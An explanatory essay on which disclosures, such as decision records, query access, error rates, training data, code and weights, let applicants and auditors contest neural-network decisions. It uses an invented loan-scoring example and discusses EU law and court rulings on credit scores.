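# Which disclosures let outsiders contest the decisions of neural networks

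## What a neural network consists of and what can be disclosed

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into an output through many small arithmetic steps, using numbers that a training procedure has fitted to past examples. It is one kind of learned model, a program whose behaviour comes from such fitted numbers rather than from rules that a person wrote. Banks, benefit offices and police forces use learned models to score loan applications, select claims for investigation and match faces in photographs, and some of the resulting decisions are wrong. To show that a decision is wrong, a challenger (a person contesting a decision about themselves, or the lawyer or expert acting for them) needs information that the organisation holds. So does an auditor, an outsider who tests a system for errors across many people or cases.

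In an invented example, a lender has built a neural network that gives every loan application a score between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the applicant will repay. The lender refuses every application that scores below 0.60, so it refused an applicant who scored 0.57.

Real lenders more often do this job with models built from decision trees, which sort applicants through a series of splits such as "income above 30,000 or not". *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports on workshops that European banking supervisors held with 13 banks. The banks mainly used tree models for credit scoring, and where they used neural networks, it was mainly to detect fraud. The sample is small, and Singh and colleagues warn against generalising from it. A tree model is also a learned model, so a challenger would ask its owner for much the same material. The fitted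 numbers differ most, since an expert can follow one applicant's path through a single tree by eye, which nobody can do with a sizeable neural network.

### How the lender's software reaches a decision

Code that the lender's staff wrote first collects the application form, a credit bureau's file and the account history, and turns them into a row of numbers, such as income in thousands, debt as a share of income, and 1 for self-employed or 0 for salaried. If a field is empty, the code fills in a substitute value. The network multiplies and adds these numbers, using its fitted weights, until a single number, the score, remains. Further code either compares the score with the threshold and marks the application as approved or refused, or passes the score to a loan officer who decides.

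The invented lender decides by threshold alone, but practice at that last step varies. *AI workshops with banks 2025* (European Central Bank, 2025) reports that, in the same workshops, the models supported human decisions on credit, except for small retail loans, which some banks automated. The banks also meant different things by keeping a human involved. In some cases, a person only explained the decision to a customer who asked.

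*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) uses a notation for such decisions in which x̃ is the recorded facts about the applicant, p̂ is the fitted model and τ (tau) is the threshold. The lender approves the loan if p̂(x̃) > τ and otherwise refuses it. In the example, p̂(x̃) = 0.57 and τ = 0.60, so the lender refuses the loan. The tilde indicates that recorded facts can differ from the true ones, and the hat that the model only estimates the probability of repayment. Data alone cannot determine the threshold. The lender has to choose how many refusals of good borrowers to accept to reduce defaults, which Freiesleben and colleagues treat as an ethical choice.

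### Identical code, opposite decisions

The smallest possible network has one unit and takes one input, x, which is 1 for a self-employed applicant and 0 for a salaried one. Its source code comes to three lines:

- z = b + w·x
- score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
- refuse if score < 0.60

The second line converts any number z into a score between 0 and 1. For example, z = 0 gives 0.50 and z = 1.39 gives 0.80. The code contains no values for the two weights, b and w, because training sets them.

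Training starts with both weights at zero, so everyone scores 0.50. For each past borrower, the training code subtracts the score from what happened (1 if the borrower repaid, 0 if not). It then adds a small fraction of that difference to b, and x times that amount to w. It repeats this for all the borrowers until the corrections cancel out. For this tiny network, that happens when each group's score equals the share of that group that repaid.

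Suppose the lender trains on 100 salaried borrowers, of whom 80 repaid, and 100 self-employed borrowers, of whom 50 repaid. Now suppose it trains the same program on records from another region, where the two repayment rates are reversed.

| Training data | b | w | Salaried applicant | Self-employed applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First region: 80% of salaried and 50% of self-employed borrowers repaid | 1.39 | −1.39 | 0.80, approved | 0.50, refused |
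| Second region: 50% of salaried and 80% of self-employed borrowers repaid | 0 | 1.39 | 0.50, refused | 0.80, approved |

Every decision flips, although the source code is unchanged. An expert who received only the code would see the same three lines in both cases and could not tell which applicant the lender would refuse. The weights alone are no more useful, because someone who does not know what x stands for or where the threshold lies cannot interpret the pair 1.39 and −1.39.

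With one unit, a reader who has both can see at once what the network does. A negative w, for example, means that self-employment lowers the score. Statisticians call this one-unit network logistic regression. Larger networks can't be read this way. Their units are arranged in layers. Each unit passes its sum through a curved function, and the results become the inputs of the next layer. The source code specifies this layout, called the architecture. A network with 20 inputs, two layers of 50 units and one output has 3,651 weights, and a weight in the second layer multiplies a mixture of all 20 inputs. No single number in the file shows whether self-employment lowers the score. Larger networks also usually start training from random weights, so a second run on the same data generally ends with different ones.

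### The material a lender could hand over

Six objects of disclosure matter for a challenge or an audit.

| Object | What it is | What physically changes hands |
|---|---|---|
| Decision record | The inputs, score, threshold, model version and time stored for one decision | One entry from a database, as a file or a printout. For the applicant: the recorded income and debts, 0.57, 0.60, a version number and a date |
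| Query access | The ability to submit chosen inputs and see the outputs | A login or a programming interface. The model stays with the lender, and only answers come back |
| Evaluation results | Measurements of the model's errors on test cases, usually by its developer or a paid assessor | A report or spreadsheet of error rates, sometimes with the score for each test case |
| Training data | The examples, with their labels, to which training fitted the weights | Files with one row per past borrower and a column for whether that borrower repaid |
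| Source code | The human-written programs that prepare data, define and train the network, and turn its output into a decision | Text files, usually a copy of the folder in which the developers keep them |
| Weights | The fitted numbers that, with the architecture, determine what the network computes | A file of numbers, or a supervised session on a machine that the file never leaves |

A request for "the data" is too vague. The EU's AI Act, in the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, distinguishes four kinds. Developers use training data to train a system by "fitting its learnable parameters", which are the weights. They use validation data to tune settings that training does not fit, such as the number of layers. Testing data are for an independent check before the system goes on the market, and input data are what the system receives when it produces an output. The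 applicant's own record is input data. It need not appear in the other three kinds, so a lender could truthfully answer a request for "the training data" without including it.

A challenger can use the version number in the decision record to identify which weights to request. None of the banks in the ECB workshops let a model keep learning after deployment. When a model stops learning at deployment, its weights stay fixed between releases, so each version number should correspond to one weights file.

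Computer scientists sort much of this material by how far an outsider can see into the system. Query access is called black-box access. White-box access covers the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes for each input. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) also includes gradients, which measure how much an output changes when an input or a weight changes slightly, and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further). It uses "grey-box" for partial views of the inner workings. Source code, training data, documentation and the developer's own evaluation results fall under "outside-the-box" access, because they describe how the developer made and used the system. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) separates white-box from outside-the-box access in the same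 way.

Definitions of white-box and grey-box access vary. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) includes the training data and the whole training pipeline in white-box access, and defines grey-box access as logs and other deployment records without the weights. A decision record would count as grey-box material under this scheme, but it has no obvious place in the scheme of Casper and colleagues, which was made for audits of whole systems. The difference could matter in practice, because an order granting "white-box access" might oblige a lender to produce only the file of weights, or also the records of every past borrower. The narrow meaning, weights and intermediate values only, is more useful because an investigator often gets one part without the others. Dehghantanha and Homayoun mention weights without training data as a typical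 case. It is better still for a challenger to request each item by name.

### Who receives it

An applicant who gets a copy of their own decision record learns little about the lender's business, but once the lender publishes the model's weights, nobody can take them back. Who receives a disclosure therefore matters as much as what it contains, and four kinds of recipient come up often.

The affected person usually receives the least information. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them, and its high-risk list includes credit scoring of individuals. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the organisation using the system must explain, in a "clear and meaningful" way, what part the system played in reaching the decision and what the decision's main elements were. This is an explanation in words,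 and the article does not mention the score, the training data or any chance to run queries.

Regulators and courts can compel much more. According to the European Commission's *Article 74* page, the authorities that enforce the Act (for a bank, normally its financial supervisor) have full access to documentation and to training, validation and testing data, as far as their task requires it. They can get source code only if they give reasons, need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and have first exhausted tests based on the data and documentation or found them insufficient. Neither rule mentions the weights. Both articles depend on the Act's classification of high-risk systems, and the law firm summary Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date of the high-risk rules for systems of this type.

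A court can order one party to a lawsuit to disclose material to the other. If the holder objects that the material is a trade secret, the court can add a protective order limiting who may see it and how they may use it. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, points out that this route is available only after formal proceedings have begun, whereas people contest most automated decisions earlier, in administrative appeals, workplace disputes and complaints to online platforms.

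A vetted auditor is an expert whom the holder, a regulator or a court allows to see confidential material under certain conditions. Casper and colleagues describe several such arrangements. Under a confidentiality agreement, the auditor can run analyses on the weights through an interface that prevents copying, or can work in a secure room at the developer's site. Everyone else sees only the auditor's findings. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) defend this arrangement for the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems, arguing that many relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret.

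Public disclosure reaches journalists, competitors and future applicants. It can range from a model card, which is a short document on a model's performance and design choices, to downloadable weights. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists outside researchers and civil society groups as typically having only black-box access unless the weights are released. It lists third-party auditors as typically having grey-box access and regulators as having grey-box or white-box access. The developer's own teams are the only group it lists with white-box access alone.

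### Understanding, contesting and auditing

The lender's refusal letter might give "high debt relative to income" as the reason. It might instead contain a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the inputs would have changed the decision. For example, the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been $5,000 higher. Either explanation helps the applicant understand the refusal, but as Stewart puts it, an explanation answers "Why this decision?" and leaves open "Was it correct?"

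An applicant can also use the counterfactual sentence to plan, for example by earning another $5,000 and applying again. The technical literature calls this recourse, and Freiesleben and colleagues stress that it assumes the refusal was correct. An applicant who contests the refusal suspects that it was a mistake. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability as providing information that gives a person sufficient basis to demand that the decision-maker revoke the decision. For the applicant at 0.57, that information could be proof that a recorded debt belongs to somebody else, together with evidence that the score passes 0.60 once the lender removes the debt.

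Auditing concerns the model's behaviour across many applicants. An auditor might run ten thousand old applications through the network and compare the scores with whether the borrowers repaid. Huang and Grote place such questions under justification, meaning whether an organisation can defend using the model at all. They note that developers and decision-makers have to show that a model is reliable, while a person contesting a decision has to find the error in it. An audit also doesn't settle whether an individual decision was right. A network with very low error rates still refuses some people who would have repaid, and the applicant may be one of them. If an audit found that the network underrates self-employed borrowers as a group, a self-employed applicant at 0.57 would still have to show that the fault moved their own score across the threshold.

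## Deciding which error to allege and what would prove it

The applicant refused at 0.57 could allege any of six errors. A debt on the record may belong to someone else. The lender's software may have misread a correct income figure or applied the wrong threshold. The network may be wrong too often, for everyone or for self-employed people in particular. It may have learned to predict something other than repayment. The lender may have used a different model or procedure from the one it describes. Or everything may have worked as intended, but the criterion itself may be unlawful or unrelated to repayment.

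How much access to ask for depends on the allegation. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) studies disputes over evidence in lawsuits about AI and other automated systems. It proposes that courts start from the minimum access a claimant needs to "reproduce the elements of the cause of action", meaning the facts the legal claim rests on. More access is pointless if the claimant can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the holder has. The table applies this idea to the loan.

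| Error | Allegation about the loan | Least disclosure that could prove it | Looks relevant but would not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact about the person | The record includes a namesake's debt | Decision record, plus one rerun without the debt | Counterfactual explanation about a different input |
| Software mishandled a fact or the threshold | The code read a monthly income as an annual one | Decision record with values before and after preparation, and the written threshold policy | Weights |
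| Model errs too often, overall or for a group | The network refuses too many self-employed people who would repay | Error rates by group, with counts, or query access plus cases with known outcomes | Explanation of the applicant's own refusal |
| Wrong target or accidental cue | The network predicts late payment, not default | Definition of the training label, plus scores and final outcomes for past borrowers. For a cue, queries that change only the cue | Accuracy measured against the same label |
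| Stated model or procedure not used | Nobody reviewed the case, although the letter says an officer did | Log of the version, times and staff actions. For a wrong version, also a rerun on the stated one | Validation report on the stated model |
| Unlawful or irrelevant criterion | The network marks applicants down for their age | List of inputs, or queries that change only age | Overall accuracy |

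### Wrong facts and faulty software

To overturn the refusal because of a wrong fact, the applicant must show what the lender recorded, using the decision record, and what is true, using their own papers. They must also show, by having the model rerun once with the true value, that it would have brought approval. If the score rises to 0.63 without the namesake's debt, the refusal was wrong, but if it rises only to 0.59, the refusal stands despite the lender's mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues prove a general version of this argument. It assumes that the model is correct, which the lender can dispute only by doubting the model it relied on.

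A counterfactual explanation is a poor way to find such mistakes. Huang and Grote imagine a mortgage applicant whose bank has recorded her debt-to-income ratio wrongly. If the bank tells her it would have approved her with a ratio below some figure, and her true ratio is already below it, she will spot the error. But the bank's software could just as easily generate an explanation about her savings, which would not reveal the error. The bank could more easily show her the record and ask whether it is right.

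A software fault can occur even when the form is correct. Suppose an applicant enters an income of $3,000 a month, and the code passes it to the network as $3,000 a year instead of $36,000. To prove the fault, the challenger needs both the number on the form and the number that reached the network. If the lender kept only the form, it may be enough to run the same application twice, with the income entered once as $3,000 a month and once as $36,000 a year. To prove that the lender applied the wrong threshold, the challenger needs only the score and the lender's written policy. For example, if the policy sets a threshold of 0.55 for existing customers, an existing customer who scores 0.57 should be approved.

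The weights would not expose either fault, because the network's arithmetic was correct for the number it received. A general description of the method would not help either because, as Cen and colleagues point out, it fits many programs, and the differences that matter legally often lie in data preparation and threshold values.

### A model that errs too often or learned the wrong thing

Suppose an auditor runs the network on old applications from borrowers who repaid in full, and it scores 10% of the salaried borrowers and 25% of the self-employed below 0.60. Those two rates, with the number of borrowers behind each, are the core of the proof. However, they cover only people the lender accepted, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

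The challenger also has to choose a measure of error before asking for figures. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a statistical score (not a neural network) that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news outlet ProPublica argued that the score wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk more often. The developer replied that the score was calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same risk in each group. The same data supported both positions. The same conflict can arise with a neural network, since both measures use only scores and outcomes.

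Training data can offer clues to an error, such as a shortage of self-employed borrowers, but they cannot prove that the model makes it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains that the same data can produce many different models, depending on how the developer trains them. Details of the training procedure and the architecture are also insufficient, and the paper concludes that an auditor needs at least query access to the trained model. The developer's error rates can replace queries if the challenger has good reason to trust them.

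The wrong-target allegation concerns the label in the training data. Suppose the lender wants to know who will repay, but its staff trained the network on a proxy label, "never more than 30 days late". Self-employed people with irregular incomes may often pay late and still pay in full. To prove the allegation, the challenger needs to know what the label records and how the network scores past borrowers whose final repayment the lender knows. If late payers who repaid everything get low scores, the network has learned the wrong thing for the lender's purpose. An accuracy report could easily mislead, because a developer who tests against the same label can truthfully claim 95% accuracy at predicting late payment.

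Even if the label is fine, the network may have learned an accidental cue. Perhaps many defaulters in the training data applied through one broker, whose forms left out the phone number, and the network learned to treat a missing phone number as a sign of risk. Two otherwise identical queries, one with a phone number and one without, would show whether the omission moved the applicant's score across 0.60. But someone has to think of testing the phone number, which is a good reason to look at the training data before running queries.

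### A different procedure or an unacceptable criterion

An applicant needs no statistics to contest a refusal if the letter says that a loan officer reviewed the application but the log records the letter two seconds after the score. The model's accuracy doesn't matter, because even a perfect model would not fulfil a promise of human review. Cen and colleagues describe a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth in which contract claims went ahead on similar grounds. The insurer's policies promised that physicians would make care decisions, but the patients allege that a prediction tool made them. The argument would be the same whether or not that tool was a neural network.

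Logs can be deleted, however. In a Canadian visa case that Cen and colleagues also discuss, the applicant could not get the spreadsheets from the officers' display software because the authorities deleted them daily. A challenger who suspects this kind of error should ask the holder to preserve the records before arguing about access to them.

The remaining allegation is that the decision was unlawful even though the facts were right and the model accurate. If the law forbids lenders to use age at all, the list of inputs may be enough to prove this. If it forbids only marking applicants down for age, the applicant can submit the same application with an age of 45 instead of 62 and see whether the score rises from 0.57 to, say, 0.64. Huang and Grote argue that the applicant may rely on this result even if a smaller change, such as slightly more income, would also have brought approval. Both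 explanations can be true, so a lender that chooses which one to give can cite income and leave out age.

Testing features one at a time can also miss the problem. In Huang and Grote's example, a job applicant would still have been rejected if she were white, or if she were a man, but would have got an interview as a white man. With k suspect features that can each be switched or left alone, there are 2^k − 1 combinations to test, which is 7 for three features and 1,023 for ten. A query also cannot switch a characteristic that is not an input. If a postcode stands in for ethnicity, the challenger can vary the postcode, but will probably need outcomes by group to show that it stands in for ethnicity.

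A challenger also needs evidence from outside the model to show that a criterion is irrelevant. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, a job applicant with bipolar disorder whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs after he took personality tests. Even if Behm proved that better test results would have got him an interview, he would not have shown that the tests were irrelevant to the work. He could add reports from past jobs, which indicated that his disorder had not affected his performance.

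### Individual and systemic proof

If a model is right in 95% of cases, a challenger has to show that their own case is among the other 5%, and the accuracy figure can't show that. A much higher error rate wouldn't show it either. Suppose 40 of every 100 self-employed people whom the lender refuses would have repaid. All 100 can cite that figure, including the 60 who would not have repaid. *From Stem to Stern* (2024) recounts that students protesting in 2020 against the algorithm that set British school exam grades (a statistical formula, not a neural network) carried signs reading "Your algorithm does not know me". Their complaint was fair, but it did not identify which grades were wrong.

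A person can show that a decision is wrong by giving a reason why the model's pattern does not apply to them. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts chronic fatigue for a patient because he is vegan, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. The patient has thalassaemia, a condition in which people tend to have too much iron, so the pattern does not apply to him. For the self-employed applicant, the reason might be a signed two-year contract that guarantees an income. Freiesleben and colleagues call this kind of fact overruling evidence because it is outside the model's inputs and would raise the probability of repayment above the threshold.

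An explanation of one refusal has the opposite limitation, because it cannot show a group disparity, which is a difference between two rates. Two lenders could send the same letter, "approved if your debts were $3,000 lower", while one refuses good self-employed and salaried borrowers at the same rate and the other refuses good self-employed borrowers two and a half times as often as good salaried ones. People may not even know that a decision excluded them. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) describes a complaint about a Facebook tool that let employers show job advertisements only to men. The lawyer had trouble finding plaintiffs because users could not know which advertisements they were missing.

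Explanations can also reassure people who ought to be suspicious. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports research in which students judged decisions fairer when they came with a simplified explanation, even though the decisions were equally biased.

Scholars disagree about how much an individual explanation proves. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) argues that a rejected candidate has a specific claim for the employer to answer if they learn that stand-ins for a protected characteristic lowered their score by a stated number of points, and that the decision would otherwise have been favourable. Freiesleben and colleagues are more sceptical. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's score. This odd result suggests that the model is wrong about this application or a similar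 one. But the mistake may be that it scores the larger loan too high, while the applicant's score of 0.57 for the smaller loan is correct.

The two views mostly concern different errors. If the law forbids a criterion, a decision that depends on it is wrong for that reason alone, and a counterfactual can show that dependence. A surprising counterfactual doesn't prove that the network misjudged the chance of repayment, though it is a reason to investigate further.

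Retraining can provide a stronger kind of individual evidence. Suppose the lender trains the network 20 times on the same data, changing only arbitrary choices such as the random starting weights, and all 20 versions perform equally well. For this applicant, 13 versions refuse and 7 approve. At least 7 versions must be wrong, because 13 are wrong if the recorded facts warrant approval and 7 are wrong if they warrant refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that a model from this training process decides the case wrongly with a probability of at least the smaller of the two shares, here 35%.

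They count such disagreement among the kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision. That seems too strong for most cases, because the smaller of two shares can never exceed one half, so the bound alone can't show that a refusal was probably wrong. Huang and Grote distinguish evidence sufficient to trigger a review from evidence sufficient to overturn a decision. A 13-to-7 split looks like the first kind, a good reason for a person to examine the file.

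Individual complaints can also be combined to prove a systemic problem. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that tests, as each report of harm arrives, whether some subgroup is harmed disproportionately. On mortgage decisions, the method found subgroups already known to fare worse, using a fraction of the data behind the original discovery. It depends on assumptions about who reports, since a group that complains more readily could look worse treated than it is.

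### Burden of proof, money and expertise

The burden of proof can decide a case before anyone examines the model. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats it as a choice of null hypothesis, the claim that stands until the evidence refutes it. With 20 borrowers in each group, the earlier rates of 10% and 25% mean 2 people against 5, a difference that could easily be chance. With 1,000 in each group, they mean 100 against 250, which would be hard to attribute to chance. A lender therefore gains by releasing few records if the law presumes that it complies, and by releasing many if it has to prove compliance.

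Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose a compromise in which the holder first discloses error rates by group, which carry little risk of exposing trade secrets or helping applicants game the system. Strong disparities then create a rebuttable presumption in favour of further disclosure. This would ease what Cen and colleagues call a "Catch-22", in which a claimant needs evidence to justify a request for evidence.

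Winning access is of little use to a claimant who lacks the means to use it. According to Cen and colleagues, those who hold the models, data, documents and logs also have an advantage over claimants in expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. In its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, the New York Times said its side had spent over 150 hours gathering evidence from the training data on machines that OpenAI supplied. The Times's side then lost the programs and results stored on one of those machines, and each side blames the other.

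A challenger acting alone should therefore usually start with the decision record and the log, even if they suspect bias against a whole group. They can check both against their own papers, and showing that a recorded debt is wrong may win them the loan without any statistics. An allegation about error rates suits a regulator, a charity or a group of claimants who can pay a statistician. A lone challenger can begin work on the wrong-target allegation, since reading a label definition takes an hour, but measuring the definition's effect requires an expert and other people's records.

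Stewart offers some evidence on access and resources from 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Among the resolved cases, challengers with at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of 109, compared with 1 of 11 for challengers without access. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no evidence failed. Well-resourced challengers, such as government agencies, obtained evidence in all 85 of their resolved cases.

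These figures can't show that access causes success, as Stewart acknowledges, because lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove and strong cases are more likely to win disclosure. One researcher coded all the cases, and two of the paper's tables give different counts of the challengers without evidence who lost (10 and 12). In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the plaintiffs could state a specific, testable claim. This tilts the comparison because it probably moved weaker cases into the group without access.

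### What a right to contest requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision, but it specifies much less about what they need to do so. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) notes that the regulation does not explicitly link this right to its duties to provide information, so the information people receive need not help them contest anything. Freiesleben and colleagues propose a broader reading, not settled law, under which the regulation arguably already entitles people to see the facts recorded about them, run a limited number of queries, learn whether equally good models disagree and submit overruling evidence.

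Other scholars start from procedure. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right modelled on due process, alongside regulation of whole systems. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021) draws a sequence of steps from written submissions by bodies such as the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner. A person has to learn that a decision exists and that they can contest it, get an explanation, find a route to a review, and receive a new decision. Most of these steps don't involve disclosing a model. *Designing for Contestation* (2021), which draws on administrative law, argues that existing systems for contesting algorithmic decisions are underdeveloped.

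Stewart similarly points out that a challenge can fail even after the explanation arrives, because the person may have no evidence, no forum, no standard by which to win, or no remedy. For instance, a credit bureau might accept that an entry is wrong but never correct it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for prompt and impartial reconsideration with a remedy, and warns that organisations can gain deference by displaying procedures that change little in practice.

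Critics object to the cost, and to holding algorithms to a stricter standard than human decision-makers. Some would rather have independent institutions establish that a model is safe, much as they do for medicines. Huang and Grote reply that this removes the individual's agency, and they propose case workers who would help people choose which queries to run. They leave open how much cost is tolerable. Individual procedures also have a practical benefit, because one person's challenge can uncover an error that affects many others, as Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes.

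Overruling evidence shows most clearly why information is not enough. The lender's network has no input for a signed two-year contract, so no rerun can take it into account. Someone with the authority to approve a loan that scored 0.57 has to read the contract and judge how it changes the chance of repayment. Some banks in the European Central Bank's workshops have employees whose only role is to explain decisions. An applicant who takes the contract to such an employee could be right about the error and still not get the loan.

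## Getting the record of the decision

If the applicant who was refused at 0.57 asks for "my file", the lender chooses what to send. A better request for the decision record lists seven items.

| Item | What the lender's record might contain | What the applicant can check it against |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, before and after preparation | Monthly income 2,400 | Payslips and tax returns |
| Source of each input | Income typed in by a branch employee, debts from a credit bureau | The application form and the bureau's own file |
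| Score | 0.57 | Any score in the refusal letter |
| Threshold | 0.60 | The written policy for that type of loan |
| Model version and time | Version 7, 3 March, 14:02 | The lender's list of versions in use that day |
| Human step | None, or an officer's name and actions | Any promise of human review |
| Reasons given | "Income too low" | The recorded inputs |

People often forget to ask where the data came from. If a credit bureau supplied an incorrect debt, correcting the lender's record doesn't change the bureau's file, and the bureau will report the same debt to the next lender.

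### Proving that a wrong input changed the result

Suppose the applicant earns $4,200 a month and the branch employee swapped two digits when entering that figure. The payslip and the record together prove the mistake. To prove that it mattered, the applicant asks the lender to run the application twice on the model version named in the record, once with the recorded income and once with the correct income.

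One run uses the recorded inputs unchanged and should give 0.57 again. If it doesn't, something besides the income has changed since the decision, perhaps the model or the preparation code, and the comparison is unreliable. The other run changes only the income, to 4,200. If it gives 0.76, the typing error caused the refusal.

The lender should correct the income on the form and run the preparation code again, because the code also uses income to compute the applicant's debt share. If the applicant pays $900 a month on existing debts, the code computes a debt share of 37.5% from the wrong income and 21.4% from the right one. Correcting only the network's income input would leave the debt share at 37.5%, and the score would probably be too low.

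Rerunning the application on a newer version is no substitute, because that version might approve the applicant for unrelated reasons. The applicant also has to trust that version 7 made the decision, and proving that takes separate checks.

### The ten-euro phone contract

In the EU, two articles of the GDPR support a request for the record of a decision. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, and it gives people the right to contest them. Article 15 entitles people to a copy of their data and, for these decisions, "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

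The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment. An automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found CK's finances too weak. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain the logic, and the bureau challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret. The bureau had already given CK a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled that this did not let CK understand the score.

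The bureau sent nothing more. The City of Vienna, whose job was to enforce the ruling, refused because it considered that the bureau had done enough. CK then went to court to have the ruling enforced. The Vienna Administrative Court noticed that the information CK had received, including the score, showed very good credit standing, yet in the profile actually used, CK was rated as unable to afford €10 a month.

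The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum that the bureau should disclose:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula that produced the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, as when every age from 30 to 39 counts alike

So that CK could check these, the expert also wanted a list of scores computed under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's own score.

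This list suits a points-based scorecard, and the judgment does not mention a neural network. For a neural network, the formula would be the architecture and thousands of weights, which CK could not have read. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* classes the intervals as disclosure of "feature engineering", the step that turns raw facts into inputs. To provide the same information, a neural network's owner would have to disclose the code that prepares its inputs, or a description of that code. The list of other people's scores would work for either kind of model if it included those people's inputs.

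The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to reach the result. Under paragraph 59, neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The system's complexity does not excuse its owner from giving an explanation (paragraph 61). Paragraph 62 suggests that the Vienna court could accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result.

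The word "actually" matters because CK had received a description that did not fit the decision. The Court held that the bureau must explain how it reached the adverse result and, if the two results did differ, why. CK could use the ordinary right to a copy of one's data to obtain the adverse profile and check the underlying data. A European applicant should therefore request the data, the profile and the explanation in the same letter.

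However, the Court did not adopt the expert's list, which the Vienna court had thought was the only way for CK to verify what the bureau said. A person who receives a short, clear explanation under paragraph 62 still cannot tell from the explanation alone whether it is true.

The Court also held, in paragraphs 74 to 76, that an owner who believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule. The same procedure could cover the expert's list of other customers' scores.

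### National courts since the judgment

Two Bavarian regional courts reached opposite results within ten weeks of the judgment. LG München II (2025) dismissed a claim about a credit score. It held that the logic must be explained only if Article 22 covers the decision, and it accepted the trade secret objection. LG Bayreuth (2025) ordered the defendant to disclose the score, the stored data behind it and the weight of each item, and held that the credit bureaus' trade secret did not prevent this disclosure.

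Austria's Federal Administrative Court sided with the individual in August 2025. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the credit agency in that case had denied making automated decisions. The court held that calculating a score counts as an automated decision if other companies rely on it substantially when deciding on contracts.

The most detailed application came in late 2025 from the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes a person who applied for a €5,000 loan in July 2018 and had no negative payment entries. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%. The bank's scale classed that score as "significantly increased to high risk", and the bank refused the loan. An applicant who obtains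 only the score, without the scale or threshold, could easily mistake it for a good one.

The court held that SCHUFA must rank the factors by their influence on this score, say why they help to predict repayment and explain how changes in the data would alter the result. It does not have to reveal its formula or its comparison groups. PPC Land describes the score as comparing people with statistically similar groups, and nothing suggests that a neural network produced it. With a simple scorecard, the ranking follows from the points lost on each factor. A neural network does not assign points to each factor, so its owner would have to choose a method for ranking the inputs.

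The applicant in Wiesbaden waited more than seven years for this ruling, and even then the court left it to the regulator to decide how to make SCHUFA comply.

A more recent Austrian decision narrows the right to a copy of the inputs. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports that in June 2026 the Supreme Administrative Court ruled that general economic statistics do not become personal data merely because a bureau uses them to score someone. If the invented lender's network takes the regional unemployment rate as an input, the lender could leave that rate out of the applicant's copy. The court did not decide whether the duty to explain the logic covers such statistics, so the applicant should ask for them as part of that explanation.

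### When a person makes the final decision

The Munich ruling shows why the request should cover the human part of the decision. A lender whose loan officer makes the final decision can argue that Article 22 does not apply and that it owes no explanation of the logic. If the record shows that the officer approved every refusal within seconds, the applicant has a good argument that Article 22 does apply.

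Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly closes this gap. It covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, so it also applies when a person decides with the system's help. According to the text on the European Commission's page, the right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so an applicant would normally rely on the GDPR to contest a fully automated refusal. AlgoSoc therefore expects the new right to have limited practical effect, but it could add most when an officer took a real part in the refusal. The European banks in Singh and colleagues' workshops mainly used neural networks for fraud detection, where the right would add little because the Act's high-risk entry for credit scoring excludes it.

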